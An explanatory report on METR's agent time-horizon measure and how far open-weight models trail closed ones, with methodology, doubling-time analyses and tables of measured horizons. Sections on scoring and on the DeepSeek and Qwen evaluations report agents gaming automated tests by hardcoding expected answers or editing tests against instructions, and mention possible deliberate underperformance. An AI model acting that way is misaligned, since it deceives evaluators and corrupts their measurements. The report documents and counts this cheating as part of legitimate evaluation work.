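# Agent time horizons as a measure of how far open-weight AI models lag closed ones

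## What is being compared, and in what units

A large language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the model produces useful text. Some developers publish these weights and others keep them private. The most capable models have so far been private, with published ones following some months later. Governments, security researchers and companies want to know how many months, and the answer depends a lot on the kind of work used for the comparison. Two common kinds of test are sets of short questions and sets of jobs that would take a skilled person minutes, hours or days. The time horizon, a measure that the research nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) introduced in March 2025, is based on such jobs.

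### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek's V3 and R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-5. The developer of a closed model keeps its parameters private, and outsiders can use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface.

Whether a model counts as open-weight or closed depends on how it was released, not on which company or country it came from. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on August 5, 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the larger Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface. Some developers restrict how others may use the weights they publish, but these models still count as open-weight.

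The closed frontier is the set of the most capable closed models that the public can use on a given date. It excludes models that a laboratory has built but not released, so the lag behind the closed frontier may be shorter than the lag behind the best model in existence.

The main reason to measure the gap in months is that it shows how long defenders have to prepare, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, screen requests, ban users, repair weak safeguards and, if all else fails, withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, because people can copy the model to private machines that nobody monitors. Anyone who holds the weights can also often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests without much trouble.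 There is therefore an interval between a closed model first showing a dangerous ability and an equivalent model becoming freely downloadable. During that interval, defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same ability without the safeguards.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had observed since it began testing in 2023. By October, according to a report in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

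The lag also matters for more ordinary reasons. An organization can run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sending data to the developer, and can adapt it to its own purposes. In exchange, it must accept a model that trails the frontier by the length of the lag.

The lag is measured on models that already exist. Using it to forecast how much time there will be to prepare assumes that open-weight developers will keep following at about the same distance, which they may not do. AISI warns that its own figures do not predict whether future open-weight models will reproduce the jumps of April 2026.

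### From points to months

A difference between two test scores can't be read directly as an amount of time. If a closed model answers 70% of a set of questions correctly and an open-weight model answers 60%, the ten-point gap might represent a few weeks of progress or more than a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are and how quickly developers are improving on them. Near the top of the scale, the gap shrinks however much the models differ, because no model can score above 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They write that models are reaching this ceiling on individual benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) ever faster, and that there is no general quantitative way to compare one benchmark with another.

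Combining many benchmarks into one score helps with the ceiling but does not supply a unit of time. Using its combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January 2026 by an average of 8 points, or four months, and compared those 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released those two models about eight and a half months apart, on August 7, 2025 and April 23, 2026, so the same number of points corresponded to more than twice as much time.

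The scale can also change. In October 2025 Epoch AI described a gap of around 7 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. In Epoch's 2026 table, o3 scores 147.27 and GPT-5 scores 150.00, a gap of less than 3 points, presumably because Epoch estimates all the scores together and revises them as new results come in.

The usual remedy is to measure the gap in time, by finding the first closed model that scored as well as the open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks 324 open models, applies this method to a combined score from the firm Artificial Analysis. The widest gap on the page is 9.8 months, between Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, and DeepSeek V3, which matched its score when it was released that December.

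Dating avoids the difficulty with unequal points because it depends only on whether one score is at least as high as another. Squaring every score, or stretching the top of the scale, would keep the scores in the same order and so leave every lag unchanged.

The measured lag can depend on the choice of test, because two tests can rank the same models differently. On one test, an open-weight model may match a closed model released in March, while on another it matches only a closed model from the previous autumn. The number of months can also vary with whether one counts back from the open-weight model, counts forward from the closed one, or calculates from the speed of the frontier's general trend.

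### A question and a task

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. The model answers each question in one response, without acting in any environment. Here is a simple made-up example: "A rigid sealed container holds an ideal gas at 300 kelvin. If the temperature rises to 600 kelvin, does the pressure (A) halve, (B) stay the same, (C) double or (D) quadruple?" The model picks a letter, a program compares it with the correct answer (C), and the model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Benchmarks for current models use much harder science questions in the same form. The model can reason before it answers, but it gets no new information after reading the question and cannot try an answer to see whether it works.

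A model cannot attempt a long task on its own. It needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes its next command based on that output. The model and the scaffold together make up an agent. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds that many programmers use, and METR has used both, among others, for its measurements.

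In one task that Kwa and colleagues describe, the agent receives example files that show data in an old format and a new one. It has to infer the conversion rules and write a Python script that applies them, which takes a skilled person 56 minutes. Another task takes a skilled person eight hours. The agent must rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on a graphics processor, aiming for a thirtyfold gain in speed without losing any function.

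On the page where it publishes its measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, with little or no prior knowledge of the project. Someone who already knew the code would need less time. A typical task of several hours might be debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in light of the earlier attempts.

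A task counts as long in the relevant sense only if its later steps depend on earlier ones. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. By the same reasoning, a benchmark of a thousand science questions is a collection of short tasks, however long one person would take to finish it.

Time horizons are measured partly with question-answering, at the short end of the scale. The shortest example that Kwa and colleagues give is a multiple-choice question that asks which of four file names belongs to a shell script (a file of commands for the computer to run). People need about three seconds for it. Of the 170 tasks in the original suite, 66 were single steps of this kind, lasting from one to thirty seconds. But a model cannot reach a horizon of an hour or more on short tasks alone.

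### What a time horizon is, and what it is not

An agent's time horizon is the time people take to complete tasks on which the agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. To find it, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

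OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, using the time the task takes a person. The most common mistake is to read it as the length of time an agent can work unattended, which METR rejects outright. GPT-5's horizon of a little over two hours does not mean that it loses its way after working that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code more quickly, look fewer things up, and often produce in one go what a person would build up by trial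 and error. An agent that works all night also hasn't shown that it has an eight-hour horizon, since it may have spent the night failing at something a person could do in twenty minutes.

In a January note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labor that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. He also warns against handing over every task below the horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI," according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026).

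A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work being measured. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the same method to tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. If an open-weight model has half the horizon of a closed one on METR's main tasks, that is evidence of a gap in software work, but perhaps not in much else.

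A time horizon is measured in hours of human work, while a lag is measured in calendar months. Converting a gap in horizons into a lag requires more information, such as how fast the frontier's horizon grows. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, an open-weight model with half the frontier's horizon would be about seven months behind. If the frontier's horizon doubled every four months instead, the same model would be four months behind.

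### The same model at several distances

An open-weight model's estimated lag can depend heavily on the test, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. It matched GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, on the Artificial Analysis score, so *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it 3.4 months behind. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

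AISI estimated two different lags for cybersecurity alone. On short, specialized tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier.

AISI's figures suggest that open-weight models fall further behind as the work gets longer, but AISI considers its evidence from the long attacks weaker because it has far fewer of them than of the short tasks. The figures also compare short and long agent tasks, not question answering and agent tasks. CAISI's results do not fit the pattern neatly, since they place GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity (level with Opus 4.6) than in general. The groups used different tests and different rules for deciding that two models match, so some of the spread may have nothing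 to do with task length.

Time horizons compare open-weight and closed models more directly, by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR has measured the time horizons of models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. An open-weight model that looks three months behind on questions may be equally far behind on long tasks, in which case a cheap set of questions is enough to estimate how long defenders have to prepare. If the lag on long tasks is greater, defenders have more time than the question scores suggest, at least against attacks that require an agent to complete many dependent steps.

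## How a time horizon is estimated

METR makes many of the choices that affect a time horizon before fitting the curve, when it selects tasks and decides whose working time to count.

### Tasks and human times

The 170 tasks in METR's first suite, TH1, came from three sources. Kwa and colleagues took 97 of them from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection of software tasks lasting from one minute to 30 hours. Another seven came from RE-Bench and are difficult machine learning research problems, each with its length fixed at eight hours. METR wrote the other 66, the single-step tasks of a few seconds, so that it could place models from before 2023 on the same scale. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds.

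To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to work as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of the professionals' attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 HCAST tasks, they had no human attempts and relied on researchers' estimates.

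A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is the nth root of the product of their n times. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The geometric mean gives equal weight to someone who takes twice as long as usual and someone who takes half as long, which suits a curve on which length is measured in doublings.

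This method ignores failed human attempts, and only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. Someone who gave up after three hours might have needed six, so the successful times probably make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous re-analysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking the failures into account raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

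A time horizon depends heavily on how well the people being timed already knew the work. Kwa and colleagues timed both outside contractors and regular maintainers on a small set of problems from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. By that ratio, a one-hour horizon measured by contractors' times would correspond to about 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work.

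This affects comparisons between models less, because both horizons use the same human times. If every task took humans half the time METR assigns it, both horizons would halve and their ratio would stay the same.

### Running and scoring the agents

METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. For an open-weight model, it must also find a company that runs the model correctly and reliably and keeps no data, since some of the tasks are private. The agent then attempts a larger, separate set of tasks, with a limit on time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). An agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so METR runs each task several times (about eight in the original study and six in its current procedure).

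A program scores each attempt, and many tasks are simply pass or fail. Where the result is a number, such as the speed of a piece of code, Kwa and colleagues converted it to a pass or fail using a threshold meant to represent human performance. For HCAST, the threshold is the target the human participants were trying to reach. For RE-Bench, it is the average score people achieved in seven to nine hours.

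When tasks are scored automatically, agents can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by rewriting the tests. In its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR had OpenAI's o4-mini rate each transcript from 0 to 10 for signs of cheating. Tampering with the scoring program counted as cheating, but approximations that the instructions allowed did not. METR gave cheating runs a score of zero. It now flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before the scores are final. It also checks whether the model had enough tokens.

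METR groups tasks that are close variants of one another into families. If all tasks counted equally, a large family would have too much influence, so Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. Each task in a family of nine has a weight of one third, so the family counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

### The logistic curve

With the human times and the agent's results in hand, METR fits this formula to each agent:

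**success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log2 h − log2 t)))**

Here t is the human time for a task and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, in the same unit. Log2 is the logarithm to base 2, so log2 h − log2 t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. The parameter b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and exp is the exponential function. METR knows t for every task and looks for the h and b that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the formula gives one half.

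The method resembles item response theory, a statistical technique that estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from right and wrong answers. METR instead bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to complete it, not on the agents' results, so a horizon is measured in minutes or hours rather than on an arbitrary scale.

The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. At 80%, the odds of success are four to one, so b times the number of doublings between the 80% and 50% horizons must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.386. If both horizons are known, dividing 1.386 by that number of doublings gives b.

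In METR's June 2025 data, DeepSeek-R1-0528, an open-weight model released in May 2025, has a 50% horizon of 31.2 minutes and an 80% horizon of 3.75 minutes. The 50% horizon is 8.3 times the 80% horizon, or 3.05 doublings, so b is about 0.45. A two-hour task is 1.94 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. Multiplying by b gives 0.88, so the model's predicted chance of success on that task is 1/(1 + exp(0.88)), or about 29%. OpenAI's closed o3, released six weeks earlier, has horizons of 92.2 and 20.4 minutes, which give a b of about 0.64 and a predicted chance of success of about 44% on the same task.

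The horizons in the table are METR's, and the slopes and success rates are calculations from them.

| | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 31.2 minutes | 92.2 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 3.75 minutes | 20.4 minutes |
| Slope, b | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Predicted success, 15-minute task | 62% | 84% |
| Predicted success, two-hour task | 29% | 44% |
| Predicted success, eight-hour task | 14% | 18% |

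The gap between the two models' horizons depends on the success rate chosen. At 50%, o3's horizon is three times as long as the DeepSeek model's, and at 80% it is more than five times as long. The DeepSeek model's curve is flatter, so the two models' predicted success rates converge as tasks get longer. They meet at about 22.5 hours, and beyond that the formula gives the DeepSeek model the better chance of success. This is surely an artifact of the curve's shape, because both models fail nearly all tasks of that length and the data can't show which is better.

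Critics have also objected to the curve at ordinary lengths. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR gave it a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the curve. The critics are right that a horizon need not match the raw success rate at its own length. But there were few tasks in these ranges, so the raw rates are uncertain too, and the curve at least uses evidence from the whole suite. Kwa and colleagues call the fit fairly good, apart from a jump in success rates between the tasks that take seconds and the longer ones.

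### What 50% means for a single task

GPT-5 always solved some tasks near its time horizon and always failed others. This shows that two tasks that take humans the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. A curve that uses only human time predicts the same success rate for both.

A success rate at a given length can therefore mean either the agent's chance on a task of average difficulty for that length or its chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* quotes a reply from a contributor on METR's side, who explains that METR's method is closer to the second because the fit includes all the tasks of each length, including the unusually hard ones.

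The two readings should roughly agree at 50% if unusually hard and unusually easy tasks balance out, but they can differ widely at 80%. For a model that was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the re-analysis put the 80% horizon at about 110 minutes on the first reading and 5 minutes on the second, while METR's own figure was 42 minutes. This gap is a good reason to compare models at 50%, even though many users care more about higher reliability. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result.

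### The bootstrap interval

METR reports each horizon with a 95% interval, which it obtains by bootstrapping, or resampling its data to see how much the estimate changes. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then runs of those tasks, and fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues did this 10,000 times.

The resulting intervals are wide, running from 13 to 64 minutes for DeepSeek-R1-0528 and from 46 to 169 minutes for o3. Much of the error is common to all the models, though. A sample that happens to contain easy tasks, for example, will raise every model's horizon. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the trend than in any single model's horizon.

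The interval also treats the human times as exact. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in them, the intervals became 14% wider. A systematic error would have a larger effect. If the human times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

### From TH1 to TH2

METR released its second task suite in January 2026. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Many of the revised or removed tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that agents could exploit. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the strongest models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

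The new tasks also changed the estimated horizons. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell 57%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed, from 56 minutes to 60. Horizons from TH1 and TH1.1 therefore can't be compared directly, and the figure usually given for GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, comes from the older suite, TH1.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework that AISI developed. This seems to have affected the estimates much less than the new tasks did. When METR ran the new tasks on both systems, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. On the old tasks the differences were larger (o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect), but METR attributes most of the overall change to the new task selection and to chance variation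 between runs.

METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons. Some of the others were no longer available or did not work with the new scaffold, and some had been so far behind the frontier at release that they were unlikely to affect the trend. Leaving out that last group makes sense for tracking the frontier, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to track the models behind it.

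Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the third suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

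The update also covered work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Most of the earlier tasks had success criteria that a program could check, so a long horizon on them is not evidence of this ability.

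### How fast the frontier's horizon doubles

To find the doubling time, Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the time per doubling. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. At 80% success the doubling time was nearly the same, at 204 days, although the horizons themselves were four to six times shorter.

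The rate depends a lot on where the line begins. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times for the two suites:

| Models included | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two figures in the first row match partly because METR kept the TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 when it fitted the TH1.1 trend. In the lower rows, TH1.1 shows faster growth over the same periods because the new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of recent ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so part of the apparent speed-up between the suites comes from the choice of tasks. But growth also speeds up over time within each suite, which a change of tasks can't explain.

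Kwa and colleagues found an even faster rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. The doubling time there was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the team's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates of human completion time explain the difference. Annotators for SWE-bench Verified estimated how long an engineer already familiar with the code would need, which may understate the time an outsider would spend, particularly on the easier problems. Underestimating the times for short tasks would make the time horizon appear to grow faster than it did.

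Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that the frontier's horizon under TH2 is still doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, between the TH1.1 rates since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not clear evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in METR's original plot as four months, but the original paper's figure was seven months. Four months is close to the TH1.1 rate since 2023.

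The choice of growth rate matters even over one year. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the frontier's time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. She had allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and that her forecast already looked much too conservative to her.

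### The 16-hour ceiling

To estimate a 50% horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that agents usually failed. Most of the tasks in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR needed longer ones as agents improved.

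The intervals grew accordingly. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on a report in The Decoder. Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. With so few, the estimate depends heavily on which of them the agent solves and how often each appears in the bootstrap samples. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing task suite.

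The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that last eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Errors in the times weaken the measured relation between task length and success, which flattens the fitted curve. When nearly all the tasks are shorter than a model's horizon, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which overestimates the horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower frontier models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but does not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

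In June 2026, METR concluded that it had too few hard tasks to set an upper limit on a new model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, through testing alone. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend, based partly on information from Anthropic.

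TH2's much longer tasks raised the ceiling. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours at the usual 50% success rate, it is two and a half times the level at which METR had stopped trusting TH1.1. It is unclear how precise such a measurement can be. A single successful human attempt at a task of that length takes a week of a skilled professional's time, so it is more tempting to rely on estimates than it was for TH1.1. Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in their full title.

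The ceiling affects estimates for closed models first. DeepSeek-R1-0528's horizon of 31 minutes was far below it, and METR had plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. But calculating how many doublings separate an open-weight model from the newest closed one also requires a trustworthy horizon for the closed model, and METR's public suite could not provide one from about May to November 2026.

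## What METR measured in open-weight models

METR has published time horizons for eight open-weight models released since 2024: four from DeepSeek, two from Alibaba's Qwen family, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The longest is about an hour, far below the 16-hour ceiling.

### Six models from DeepSeek and Qwen

In June 2025, METR published a preliminary evaluation of six models that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released over the previous year. Alibaba's two Qwen models, DeepSeek-V3 and its update V3-0324 respond without a separate reasoning stage. DeepSeek-R1 and its update R1-0528 write out a long chain of reasoning before each response.

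METR ran each model eight times on each of 131 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, and also used its single-step tasks, which take a few seconds. The original study by Kwa and colleagues used only 104 tasks from those suites, but the change doesn't seem to have shifted the scale much. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, had a horizon of 54 minutes in the June data and 59 minutes in the original study.

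METR ran all six models in Triframe, one of its own scaffolds, with slight modifications for each. It accessed them through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies that host the models. METR set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 for the V3 models, 0.6 for the R1 models and 0.7 for the Qwen models.

The R1 models had a budget of 8 million tokens per attempt, and the other four had 2 million. To check whether these budgets were large enough, METR calculated what each model's horizon would have been with fewer tokens, counting any attempt unfinished at the lower limit as a failure. If the horizon levels off well before the budget runs out, more tokens would add little. METR expected this to be true of every model except Qwen2.5-72B, which it couldn't run with a higher budget because the hosted service was too unreliable. Qwen2.5-72B's measured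 horizon may therefore be too low.

METR spent about one workday per model on elicitation, which means adjusting the prompts, scaffold and settings to get the best performance from a model. It had spent longer on some earlier models, and it acknowledged that a different scaffold might be much more effective. If so, the six models were closer to the frontier than their horizons suggest. METR also warned that its setup could not reliably detect a model that underperformed on purpose.

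Cheating was rare, with 38 confirmed cases in nearly 6,300 attempts. METR inspected the transcripts that its o4-mini monitor had rated 8 or higher out of 10, and confirmed 15 cases by R1-0528, 10 by DeepSeek-V3, six by V3-0324, three by Qwen2-72B, and two each by R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. Most often the agent wrote the expected answers to the test cases directly into its solution, or edited the tests despite instructions not to. None of the 38 attempts earned a full score, so giving them zero probably had little effect on the horizons.

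Cheating made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a closed model that METR tested that November. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of the 385 attempts it checked. Counting those attempts as successes would have raised the model's horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

The table gives the horizons from the June study in minutes, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The last three rows are closed models from the same data.

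| Model | Release date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 7, 2024 | 2.2 (0.7–4.7) | 0.4 (0.1–1.0) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 19, 2024 | 5.2 (2.2–10.8) | 0.9 (0.3–2.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 26, 2024 | 18.5 (8.8–34.7) | 3.9 (1.5–8.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 26.9 (13.7–50.6) | 4.3 (1.7–10.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | March 24, 2025 | 23.1 (11.0–41.8) | 5.3 (2.3–10.9) |
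| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 28, 2025 | 31.2 (13.0–63.9) | 3.8 (1.1–11.5) |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 22.1 (11.4–40.1) | 4.6 (2.0–9.7) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 22, 2024 | 29.0 (13.0–58.4) | 4.6 (1.7–11.4) |
| o1 | December 5, 2024 | 39.2 (17.8–82.2) | 6.0 (1.9–16.5) |

METR concluded that the DeepSeek models of mid-2025 had autonomous capabilities similar to those of the frontier models of late 2024. The 50% horizon of R1-0528 supports this, since it falls between those of the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Qwen models were much further behind. Qwen2.5-72B's horizon was slightly below the 5.4 minutes of the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a year and a half earlier.

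The match between DeepSeek and the late-2024 models is only approximate. The intervals are wide, and METR did not run all the models in the same scaffold (the software around a model). METR's data file has one scaffold label for the six open-weight models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and others for o1-preview and o1. Some of the difference between two models' horizons may therefore come from their scaffolds.

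### How much the differences mean

The order of the four DeepSeek models depends on the success rate. R1-0528, the newest, has the longest 50% horizon but the shortest 80% horizon, while V3-0324 has the longest at 80%. R1-0528's 80% interval runs from about one minute to more than 11 and includes the estimates for the other three models, so the results are only weak evidence that it is less dependable than its predecessors on short tasks.

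The reversal may also be an artifact of how METR fits its curves. METR fits a separate slope for each model, so results on a few tasks can make a model's curve look unusually flat. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analyzed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. It compared METR's method with a version in which all the models share one slope, which a METR research note had already tried. The shared-slope version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better on 11 of 12 measures. If all the models share a slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so R1-0528 would lead at both success rates.

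Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether a doubling of the horizon means the same thing at every length. In METR's formula, each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. They replaced log2 t in the formula with a function, f(log2 t), and estimated its shape from the data, requiring only that difficulty never fall as human time increases. The fitted function was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 20 minutes was, on average, hardly more difficult for a model than one that takes 3 minutes.

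On the flat stretch, a small improvement in a model moves its 50% point a long way. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their versions of the curve also predicted results on left-out tasks better than the straight line did.

Five of the six DeepSeek and Qwen horizons lie in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, and R1-0528's is just above it. The horizon grew almost fourteenfold, or by 3.8 doublings, in under a year from Qwen2-72B to R1-0528. This was real progress, but probably less than 3.8 doublings would represent elsewhere on the scale. The differences between V3, V3-0324 and R1 could likewise reflect very small differences in ability. The gap between R1-0528 at 31 minutes and o3 at 92 minutes lies above the flat stretch, so the difference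 in ability should be about as large as it appears. Nguyen and Fithian used TH1.1 and the June study used TH1, but most of the tasks are in both.

### gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking

METR tested two more open-weight models in 2025. It added gpt-oss-120b to its chart in early August, the week OpenAI released it, and Kimi K2 Thinking on November 19. OpenRouter lists Kimi K2 Thinking's release date as November 6.

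Secondary tables of METR's results give horizons of about 45 minutes for gpt-oss-120b and 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures are rounded and second-hand, so they are too imprecise for comparisons that depend on a difference of a few minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result gives an idea of the uncertainty. Its horizon on the same suite was 56 minutes, and METR's interval ran from 28 to 94 minutes.

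OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b two days before the closed GPT-5, which allows a comparison of open-weight and closed models from the same developer at the same time. GPT-5 had a TH1 horizon of 138 minutes, about three times that of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI clearly could train a model with a much longer horizon than the one whose weights it published. The gap between open-weight and closed models therefore depends on what developers choose to publish as well as what they can build.

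Kimi K2 Thinking is a much larger model, with a trillion parameters in total, of which it uses 32 billion at a time. Artificial Analysis (2025) described it as one of the largest open-weight models ever and as part of a trend in which reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) improves performance on long tasks that involve tools. METR added it to the chart on the same day as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes.

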